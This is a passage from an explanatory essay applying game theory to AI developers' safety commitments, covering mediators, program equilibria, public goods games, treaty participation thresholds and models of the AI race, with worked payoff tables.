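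Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz wanted a standard that combined this kind of dominance with resistance to joint deviations by groups. They call players' strategies group dominant if, whatever the players outside a group do, no group of any size has a joint alternative that is better for all its members. This is so demanding that they think no interesting game meets it without a mediator. Joint commitment in the running example meets it because committing is weakly dominant for each developer and the two cannot both get more than 4.

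Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz then prove how rare this is. In a two-player game, an uninformed mediator can make committing group dominant if and only if each player already has a weakly dominant action in the original game. Suppose B stays out. The mediator must choose an action for A without knowing what B is doing, so for committing to always be A's best choice, that action must be best for A against anything B might do, which makes it weakly dominant. A mediator can improve little if the players' dominant actions already lead to a good outcome, so it is most useful when they lead to an outcome that both players would like to escape. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma, which Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz call "in a way, the only example". With three or more players, having dominant actions is not always enough.

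An informed mediator can reach this standard in some other games. Suppose two developers each choose one of two safety tests, and each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Neither test is dominant. If both developers commit, the mediator picks one test for both. If only one commits, the mediator copies the choice of the developer that didn't. A developer that commits therefore always ends up with the same test as its rival. An uninformed mediator could not do this because it would not know which test to copy.

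Letting the mediator see what outsiders have done does not help in chicken. For committing to be dominant, the mediator must always do what is best for its clients given those actions. If A stays out and releases, the mediator must hold on B's behalf, so A can count on getting 7. A will therefore not commit unless the plan gives it at least 7, and the same is true of B, but no outcome gives both of them 7. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find the same obstacle in zero-sum games and in many games where players compete for a limited resource. In another paper, *Routing Mediators*, they drop the requirement of dominance and show that some mediators can secure fair and efficient outcomes that withstand deviations by groups of players in a very wide class of games.

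The result is therefore unusually favourable to AI developers, but only if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that refused to sign would be unlikely to let the mediator monitor them, but it would not need to. If releasing were not always the better choice for a developer acting alone, joint commitment might still be an equilibrium, but before signing, each developer would have to judge what its rival was likely to do.

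### Conditional commitments without a shared mediator

The mediator lets each developer promise, "I will hold if you will". Each developer might instead make that promise directly, through a binding device of its own, as shops do when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price.

Such promises can be impossible to keep together. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two retailers that each promise to sell televisions for $50 less than the other, which no pair of prices can satisfy. The same problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma if one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite. If both promise to match, they could both cooperate or both defect, and the promises don't determine which.

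Their solution lets each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment, but not on the other's final action. They illustrate it with a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer then weakly dominates every other choice, for the same reason that committing does in the table above. Two flexible lawyers together carry out the mediator's plan, although each works for only one spouse.

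Kalai and colleagues require these commitments to be voluntary. A player can always choose an ordinary action without committing, and the other player's device, like an uninformed mediator, has no information about which action that is. They prove that a single set of devices can support, as an equilibrium, every outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Economists call results of this form folk theorems. The usual folk theorem requires the players to play repeatedly, but this one applies to a game they play only once.

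Some of these outcomes require the players to act on a shared random event, such as a coin toss. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10, each gets 1 if both enter, and a firm that stays out gets nothing. Advice cannot help them, because each earns more by entering, whatever the other does. They would do best to let chance decide which of them enters, for an average of 5 each. To do this without a trusted coin-tosser, each firm's device specifies a lottery and submits a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part of the sum, and use the remaining fraction to decide who enters. If one firm picks its number evenly at random, the fraction is also evenly random, whatever the other submits, so neither can rig the draw. If the devices specify different lotteries, both firms enter and get 1.

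The theorem covers two players who know each other's payoffs. It assumes that neither player can overrule their own device and that each device can detect the other's commitment, since it can't respond to a commitment it can't detect. The players must also name exactly the same lottery, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge takes substantial coordination. Cooperation can therefore still fail if developers sign up to different things.

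In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player commits by submitting a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and otherwise defects. If A submits anything else while B keeps to this program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Joint cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium and also proves a folk theorem for it, covering outcomes in which the programs randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues calculate that separate randomisation can give the two firms in the market-entry example at most about 2.78 each, because sometimes both will enter and sometimes both will stay out.

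Tennenholtz assumes that the players write in an agreed language, that every program finishes running and produces an action, and that each program can read the other's true text. An extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. In *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge point out that many different texts describe the same program. Ideally a program would cooperate with any program that behaved the same way, but comparing the behaviour of arbitrary programs is not realistic. They instead use simplified strategies, written as decision trees, and apply model checking, which automatically tests whether a system has a given logical property. Even then, deciding whether a set of strategies has a consistent outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

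Later programs look for evidence of cooperation instead of identical text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes one that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Each simulation may start another, but the chance of cooperating outright eventually ends the chain, and two such programs always cooperate. If that chance is 1 in 20, an opponent that always defects gets an average of (1/20 × 6) + (19/20 × 1) = 1.25 in the running example, far below the 4 it would get by cooperating. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the simulations could multiply faster than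 they ended.

None of these programs removes the bad equilibrium, because two programs that always defect are still best responses to each other. Also, no program is best against every program that a rival might submit, whereas committing to the mediator is weakly dominant. For example, A's rival might submit a program that cooperates only with some particular text that A has never seen. With a single mediator, developers all sign the same plan, so they have no text to match. They would lose that advantage if they signed up with different mediators that didn't recognise each other's clients, because each mediator would treat its client as having committed alone and would release that client's model.

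## What happens when there are many developers, or one stays out?

In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can punish a refusal to sign without hurting its client. With three developers, helping clients and deterring outsiders can conflict. If one refuses to sign, the other two may still gain by being cautious together, and the outsider then free rides, benefiting from their caution without being cautious itself.

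### Three developers and a shared benefit

Ivanov and colleagues study the problem with a public goods game, a standard model of a benefit that everyone shares but that individuals must give something up to provide. Each of *N* players has one unit to contribute or keep. The game multiplies the total contribution by *n*, which is greater than 1 but smaller than *N*, and splits the result equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. For AI developers, contributing could mean holding a model until it passes the joint tests. The unit would then be what a developer loses by waiting, and the shared result would be a lower risk of an accident that would hurt them all.

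With three players and a multiplier of 2, each contributed unit returns 2/3 of a unit to every player. A player therefore loses 1/3 of a unit by contributing, whatever the others do, so keeping the unit is strictly dominant. The table shows each player's gain compared with nobody contributing.

| Number contributing | Gain to each contributor | Gain to each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
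| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose a mediator contributes on behalf of the players who commit to it, provided at least two do. If A and B have committed, C gets 4/3 by staying out and 1 by committing, so it stays out. Neither A nor B would then leave, because if one did, the mediator would stop contributing for the other, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1/3. Two players therefore contribute while the third benefits without contributing, and each would prefer to be the third.

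The mediator can prevent this by sometimes not contributing when only two players commit. If it contributes for them with probability 0.75, C expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 by staying out, the same as by joining. A slightly lower probability makes joining strictly better. If C still refuses, the two clients are worse off, because each expects 0.25 instead of 1/3.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any number of players. Suppose all but one have committed, and the mediator contributes for them with probability *q*. The outsider expects *q* × *n*(*N* − 1)/*N*. If it joined, everyone would contribute and it would gain *n* − 1. It gains nothing by staying out as long as

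*q* ≤ *N*(*n* − 1) / (*n*(*N* − 1)).

With a multiplier of 2, the ceiling is 75% for three players, 62.5% for five and about 55.6% for ten. It is below 100% whenever *n* is smaller than *N*, the same condition that makes keeping the unit dominant. In every dilemma of this kind, the mediator must therefore sometimes withhold cooperation from willing clients. If nine of ten developers signed, the mediator would have to release all nine models untested at least 44% of the time to give the tenth no reason to stay out.

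The mediator has to respond more harshly when several developers refuse to sign. Suppose there are five developers, and the mediator wants signing to be worthwhile however many others have signed. With four clients, it can hold their models at most 62.5% of the time, and with three, at most 31%. With only two, it can never hold their models, because two contributors would get back less than they put in.

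Having more developers may also make each one race harder. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative scenario, a lab accepts an extra month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk by at least 5.0% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. The threshold rises because, with more labs, each one counts a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. This result assumes that the industry's total risk at a given speed stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds its own risk instead, individual labs may slow down, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

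### Why a kind mediator fails

Ivanov and colleagues compared two mediators, each trained alongside their learning programs, or agents. The first maximised the total payoff of the agents that had committed to it. The second did the same under two constraints: an agent that committed should do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stayed out should do no better than it would by committing. Whenever agents gained by staying out, training put more weight on reducing their payoffs.

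The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved and how often they committed. The multiplier was 2 for the games with 3 and 10 agents, and 5 for the game with 25.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gain, no mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Share of gain, welfare-maximising mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Share of gain, mediator that deters free riding | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
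| Commitment, welfare-maximising mediator | 66% | 16% | 12% |
| Commitment, mediator that deters free riding | 92% | 96% | 93% |

The results for three agents match the theory closely. Two contributors out of three would produce 0.667 of the possible gain, and the welfare-maximising mediator achieved 0.652. The other mediator learned to contribute for a pair with probability 0.774, compared with the calculated 0.75.

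With ten agents, the welfare-maximising mediator almost never contributed in the experiment, a much worse result than a few free riders would explain. Each contributed unit returns only 0.2 to each agent, so a group of clients gains only if it has more than five members. A group of six could last, because each member would gain 0.2 and would lose that by leaving, and it would secure 60% of the possible gain. But six agents, each learning separately, would have to commit at the same time before any of them benefited, and each would then prefer to be one of the four outsiders, who gain 1.2.

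A kind mediator fails because it spares its current clients the losses they would take from punishing outsiders, so outsiders go unpunished. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that agents discover the value of committing together more easily when smaller groups also have a reason to commit. Companies could calculate that value from a published plan instead of discovering it by chance, so the near-total failure with ten agents is weak evidence about how ten companies would behave. But the companies would have just as strong an incentive to stay out.

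A welfare-maximising mediator can achieve more of the possible gain when agents commit for longer. In another experiment, three agents played for ten turns and could contribute half their holdings each turn, again with a multiplier of 2. The mediator achieved 0.145 of the possible gain when agents could commit for only one turn at a time, and 0.963 when a commitment lasted all ten turns.

The difference comes from how holdings grow in the game. If all three agents contribute every turn, their holdings grow by half each time and each finishes with about 57.7 units. If one agent stays out for a single turn while the others contribute, its holdings grow by two-thirds on that turn instead of half. But if it must stay out for all ten turns, the other two have much less to contribute as the game goes on, and it finishes with only about 15.7 units. Free riding is less attractive when the outsider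 depends on growth that its own refusal slows down. Developers might be in that position if a serious accident would halt the whole industry, but not if each could take a quick profit and leave.

### Everyone, or a minimum number?

The simplest way to extend the two-player plan is to require every developer to commit. With ten developers, the mediator contributes for all of them if all ten commit, and for none otherwise. Committing is then weakly dominant, as it was with two, because one developer's commitment either completes the agreement or makes no difference. But if even one developer refuses, the mediator won't contribute for the other nine.

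Environmental treaties face the same problem. No third party can enforce them, and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual test for whether a group of signatories will last: no member would gain by leaving (internal stability), and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Stable groups stay small because countries can free ride, benefiting from a treaty without signing it.

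The signatories do respond when a country leaves, but too gently. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that they reduce their own efforts, which punishes both the country that left and themselves. They reduce them only as far as suits those who remain, as the kind mediator does. If one of ten players refuses in the public goods game, the other nine still gain 0.8 each by contributing. They might have threatened to contribute nothing, but once one player has refused, they would do better to contribute.

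A mediator that acts for its clients can carry out a threat that they would abandon. It has this advantage over a treaty only if the clients can't agree to change the plan after someone refuses to join. Nine companies facing a large loss would have a strong reason to ask the mediator for an exception.

Many treaties therefore come into force only when a minimum number of countries have signed. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model countries that first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then choose how much to do. In equilibrium, some but not all of them sign, and the minimum is binding. All countries may accept the rule, including those that do not intend to sign.

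The ten-player game with a multiplier of 2 illustrates why. Suppose the mediator contributes for its clients only if the minimum number commit.

| Minimum | Gain to each signatory | Gain to each outsider | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | – | 100% |

If exactly the minimum number have signed, none of them gains by leaving, because the agreement would lapse. No one else gains by joining, because the signatories are already contributing. A minimum of nine therefore produces at most nine signatories. Those who will stay out also like a high minimum, because it secures more contributions from everyone else.

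A minimum of ten signatories is best if all ten developers are willing to sign. If one will refuse no matter what, a minimum of nine saves most of the gain. But lowering the minimum can reward refusal, because the developer left out gets 1.8 instead of the 1 it would get if all ten signed. Every developer would therefore like the others to believe that it could never sign. The mediator would have to grant the exception only to a developer that would refuse even if its refusal cancelled the agreement, and the mediator may have no reliable way to identify one.

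### The cost of punishing

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* proposes giving up punishment. Each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. If at least two players agree, the mediator chooses the combination of actions that gives those players the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the actions they submitted. In the running example, both developers can submit "release" and let the mediator change it. The mediator then holds both models back, and each developer gets 4 instead of 1.

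With two players, delegating to the Pareto mediator is never worse than playing the same action alone, but with three or more it can be. In the three-player public goods game, suppose A and B delegate and C keeps its unit. The mediator contributes for A and B, because each then gets 1/3 instead of 0, and C gets 4/3. Like the welfare-maximising mediator, it lets C free-ride.

In simulations of other games, however, the Pareto mediator did better than one that punished every refusal. In one game, two agents had to clean a river so that the apples they ate would keep growing. They learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, but never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, because an agent that delegated usually did so alone, and both agents then received low payoffs. In randomly generated games, the punishing mediator's results got worse as the number of players or actions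 increased.

The Pareto mediator also did less damage than a central planner when it misjudged what its clients wanted. In a simulation of restaurant bookings, the mediator knew only public ratings, while diners also had strong private preferences. Diners could decline to delegate to the mediator, and they did better than under a planner that used the same ratings to assign everyone a table. A mediator for AI developers could easily misjudge how much a delay would hurt each company, so the freedom to decline has some value even though it permits free riding.

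The best plan depends on whether developers would sign all at once or over time. If they all signed on one day, full punishment would never be carried out in equilibrium, because nobody would refuse to sign. If they joined over several years, the early signatories would lose out by punishing those still outside, and might leave. The plan that holds a pair's models with probability 0.75 is a compromise that gives early signatories some benefit but leaves the last developer no reason to stay out.

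### Developers of unequal size

Monderer and Tennenholtz's guarantee of the highest possible total applies only to symmetric games. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues measured how far the best mediated equilibrium can fall short of the best possible outcome when players differ. In their games, each player chooses a machine to run a job, and each machine gets slower as its load grows. If two jobs differ in size and delay is proportional to load, the best mediated equilibrium can have a total delay, weighted by job size, up to 1.2071 times the minimum.

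The paper's worst case has one job of size 1 and another of about 2.41. The delay equals the load on the fast machine and is about 3.83 times the load on the slow one. If both jobs use the fast machine, each waits 3.41. Moving the small job to the slow machine would minimize total delay, cutting the large job's wait to 2.41 but raising the small job's to 3.83. The player with the small job refuses to move it, because the mediator can't threaten a wait longer than 3.41 on the fast machine.

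For more than two players with proportional delays, Davis and colleagues give an upper limit of about 2.618 times the minimum, though they know of no example above 1.2071 times. If delays can grow in any pattern, a mediator may be unable to improve on the best Nash equilibrium.

Ivanov and colleagues found a related problem in a prisoner's dilemma where one player could sacrifice its whole payoff to give the other 5. Mutual cooperation paid 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. The welfare-maximising mediator chose the sacrifice because its total of 5 exceeded the 4 from mutual cooperation, so the sacrificed player refused to commit. The best plan that both players would accept uses cooperation half the time and the sacrifice half the time. The player making the sacrifice then expects 1, the same as from mutual defection, and the expected total is 4.5. A mediator trained to respect both players'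 incentives reached a total of about 4.35.

A weaker developer may therefore refuse the plan that would make the AI industry as a whole safest. A smaller company that depends on one imminent release might need a shorter hold than its rivals, or compensation from them.

### A developer that never signs

The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, might never sign. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

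A plan that requires every developer to sign would be useless here, because the mediator would always release. The others would have to drop this developer from the required signers and decide whether their own agreement was still worth keeping. They could also increase the penalty for refusing. In the public goods game, when all the others contribute, the last player gains 1 − *n*/*N* by staying out, so a penalty larger than that would make it join. With ten players and a multiplier of 2, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8.

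Trade restrictions are one possible penalty. According to *Earth stewardship*, the threat of restricting trade with countries outside the Montreal Protocol helped that treaty protect the ozone layer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal, in which states could be certified only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. Such a threat is weaker against a developer that gives its model away, because users can copy the model without buying anything.

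If the developer stays out, its distance behind the others determines how long they can wait. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how quickly a follower catches a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research at speed *a*, and by picking up a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month from the leader's work. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

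(1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months.

Borrowing becomes less useful as the gap closes, so a follower that relies on it slows down. In the table, the follower kept pace with the leader until the leader stopped, and its own research speed stays constant. The last two columns show how far ahead the signatories would have to be.

| Share of outsider's progress borrowed from leaders | Catch-up time as a multiple of the lead | Lead needed for a 3-month hold | Lead needed for a 12-month hold |
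|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 58% | 1.5 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 80% | 2 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 94% | 3 | 1 month | 4 months |

A four-month lead would therefore cover a three-month round of safety tests even if the outsider borrowed nothing, but it would cover a year-long pause only if the outsider borrowed about 94% of its progress. Nobody has measured that share directly. Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, argues that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also describes a scenario in which tighter controls on chips and distillation would give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be enough for a year-long pause under any of the assumptions in the table.

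Growth in computing power shortens these times. In Gan's fuller model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it initially borrows 81% of its progress. It needs only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader and borrows nothing. The longer a joint pause lasts, the more vulnerable it becomes to a signatory that secretly resumes work, because available computing power keeps growing while the models do not improve. The follower that initially borrows 81% of its progress would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

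The signatories could stay ahead longer by slowing down instead of stopping. At constant speeds, a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's scenario, the leader can therefore cut the share of its computing power devoted to improving capabilities from 50% to about 0.86% without being overtaken. If it cuts the share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures assume that the follower's own research is much weaker than the leader's, which might not be true of a strong open-weight developer.

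An outsider that catches up may become more willing to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster when their capabilities run ahead of safety. In the equilibrium where firms restrain themselves, the firm behind always races, while the leader may pause until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the two are level, both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety. A developer that refuses to sign while it is behind might sign later, but the others would have to give up their lead first.

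Even if the signatories keep their lead, the outsider's model may be dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both sides race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and 27% if both do. The outsider's refusal adds only two percentage points because the calculation assumes that all danger ends once either side completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts. If each side's systems instead remain dangerous until that side completes the transition, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the probability at 79%. This second assumption seems closer to the case of an open-weight model, because its maker cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

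## Do AI developers really face a prisoner's dilemma?

The mediator's plan relies on the order of the payoffs in the running example, T > R > P > S. Researchers who model the AI race disagree about whether a developer gains by releasing when its rival holds (T > R). Most assume that it gains by releasing when its rival also releases (P > S).

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a US research organisation, model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk, and exactly one gets there first. If either accelerates, both face the same danger from an uncontrolled or misused system. If better odds of being first outweigh that danger, the countries are in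 a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger outweighs the better odds, they are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each prefers to be cautious if the other is, but would race if it expected the other to race.

Suppose arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The better odds are worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. Which game the countries are playing then depends on how much harm acceleration does.

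| Cost to each if one accelerates | Extra cost to each if both do | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Assurance |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Caution is dominant |

RAND's model assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, so only the first two rows occur in it. Racing is always the best response to racing in that model, because the first racer has already created the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change, and it does not hold in the last two rows. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how much harm the first racer does. Chicken arises only if the second racer adds more harm than the first.

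### Models in which cutting corners pays

Much later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

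In a race between two teams with full enmity, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the maximum capability is 1 and neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 1/2 in equilibrium. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. The race to the bottom therefore depends on how much the teams mind losing, and it is worst at full enmity.

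Askell and colleagues describe the same pressure without assigning numbers to the payoffs. One of their five factors is trust, and the other four are the payoffs themselves. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from joint cooperation, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by defecting alone, and lose more from joint defection. The analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. They accept that this may be wrong, because a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and from how customers respond, and some studies find that such advantages often outweigh those of going first. Drug companies also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulators, courts and customers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making an unsafe drug expensive for its seller. These pressures are weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge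 a system's safety and much of the harm falls on people other than the customers.

A third group of models drops the assumption that developers calculate, and supposes instead that they copy whichever strategy is earning more. *To regulate or not*, which appeared in 2019, introduced a race in which careful development is slower and more expensive. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, analyse a version where a developer that ignores safety may lose everything in a disaster. Let *d* be the probability of that. If careless development is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize dwarfs any income along the way, the payoffs per round, as shares of the prize, are roughly

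T = 1.5(1 − *d*), R = 0.5, P = 0.75(1 − *d*), S = 0.

Below a disaster risk of 33%, both developers do better when both race than when both are careful (P exceeds R), so neither would use a mediator. Game theorists call this deadlock. Between 33% and 67%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67%, it is an assurance game, because a developer whose rival is careful does better to be careful too. Han and colleagues treat the whole range from 33% to 78% as a dilemma, because imitation leads developers to carelessness throughout that range and to safety above it.

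Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers pledge to be careful, with sanctions for breaking the pledge. In one strategy, a developer that has pledged is careful if its rival has also pledged and careless otherwise, which is very close to the mediator's plan. The difference is that developers can break their pledges, so the sanctions have to deter them from doing so. Punishing all careless development also suppressed risk-taking in the deadlock range, where it is beneficial in the model. Voluntary pledges avoided this because developers could decline to make them.

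In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race of this type. Each round on its own is a deadlock, in which two careless players earn 2 each and two careful ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, while two careless ones expect 68 each if they escape disaster. Both players therefore do better by being careful if the risk of disaster from careless play exceeds about 13%. Players who fell behind became less careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same race to AI language models, whose policies were more extreme than people's. These experiments show how players respond to payoffs that the experimenters chose, so they aren't evidence of which payoffs real developers face.

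### Models in which restraint is stable

In all of Han's cases, the disaster strikes the developer that took the risk. If it would strike everyone, a developer might not want to race even against a cautious rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is true of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Katzke and Futerman argue that if such a system would overpower any rival's military, as people who want the US to race assume, it would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and rivals might go to war to stop its completion. They conclude that each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would.

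A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely losing control must be for building alone to be worse than nobody building. Let winning be worth *W*, losing −*W*, losing control −*D*, and nobody building 0. If the winner loses control with probability *q*, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and the post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%.

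Just above the threshold, restraint is possible but precarious. A developer should hold only if it is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*) confident that the rival will hold. With the nine-to-one ratio, the required confidence is 100% when the risk is 10%, 63% at 15% and 44% at 20%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification need not be perfect if the danger is great enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) adds differences in capability. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly equal in capability, racing is the only stable outcome for a wide range of possible harm from a catastrophe, because a small cut in safety may decide who wins. As that harm increases, the states enter an assurance game, and eventually both prefer to pause whatever the other does. At intermediate levels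 of harm, a state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to overtake it. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning is worth less or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Companies might restrain themselves even if they cared only about profit. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the disaster rate while firms are ahead of safety is constant, their result has three ranges:

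- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. Between the boundaries, the firms play an assurance game over time. Root (2026) finds a similar shift toward cooperation in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His model starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which the US and China sabotage each other, but adding a cumulative risk to everyone can create conditions for cooperation.

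*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Because a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, the harm cancels out of the equilibrium conditions, and the fear of coming second drives both sides to race. This holds if a rival is going to race anyway, since holding back would not prevent the catastrophe. But if both sides would otherwise hold back, the harm doesn't cancel, because the first to race creates the danger. The paper therefore gives a better explanation of why a race can sustain itself than of why restraint could not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a country that assumes it is in a prisoner's dilemma may bring about the race it feared.

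### The mediator in an assurance game

Suppose two developers get 4 each if both hold and 1 each if both release. If only one releases, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The mediator keeps its original plan, and the table shows developer A's payoffs.

| | B holds | B releases | B commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **A releases** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A commits** | 3 | 1 | 4 |

For A, committing is never worse than releasing, and it is better if B commits. Neither developer wants to exploit the other's caution, so the mediator only removes the fear that the other will release. Without the mediator, A should hold only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold. An adviser could recommend that both hold, and each would do best to obey if it expected the other to. But A would get 0 if it obeyed and B didn't, a risk it avoids by committing.

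But committing can be worse than holding. If B holds without signing, the mediator releases A's model, and A gets 3 instead of 4. An informed mediator can fix this by holding a lone client's model whenever the outsider holds. Committing then gives A 4, 1 and 4 across the table, which is at least as good as either alternative in every column. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing would no longer be dominant under this rule. Releasing a lone client's model even when the outsider holds is therefore necessary only if developers would really take advantage of each other.

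### The mediator in chicken

Now suppose joint release is the worst outcome for both developers. A lone releaser gets T = 6 and a lone holder gets 2. Each gets R = 4 if both hold and P = 0 if both release. If B has signed and A releases without signing, a mediator that always held B's model would let A get 6, so A would have no reason to sign. If the mediator instead releases B's model with probability *r*, A expects 6(1 − *r*). This is no more than the 4 that A would get by signing if *r* is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/3.

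At exactly 1/3, A's payoffs are as follows.

| | B holds | B releases | B commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| **A releases** | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| **A commits** | 4.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

A slightly higher probability makes signing strictly better than releasing when B has signed. But signing is not dominant because, as in the earlier version of chicken, the threat hurts the developer that signed. If B releases without signing, A gets 2 by holding and 1.33 by signing. If B will either sign or release, A does best to sign only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to sign too. A developer also gains by convincing its rival that it will release no matter what, because the rival then does best to hold and the developer gets 6. Unlike in the other two games, developers could therefore end up competing to be the one that refuses to sign.

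### Product safety and catastrophic risk

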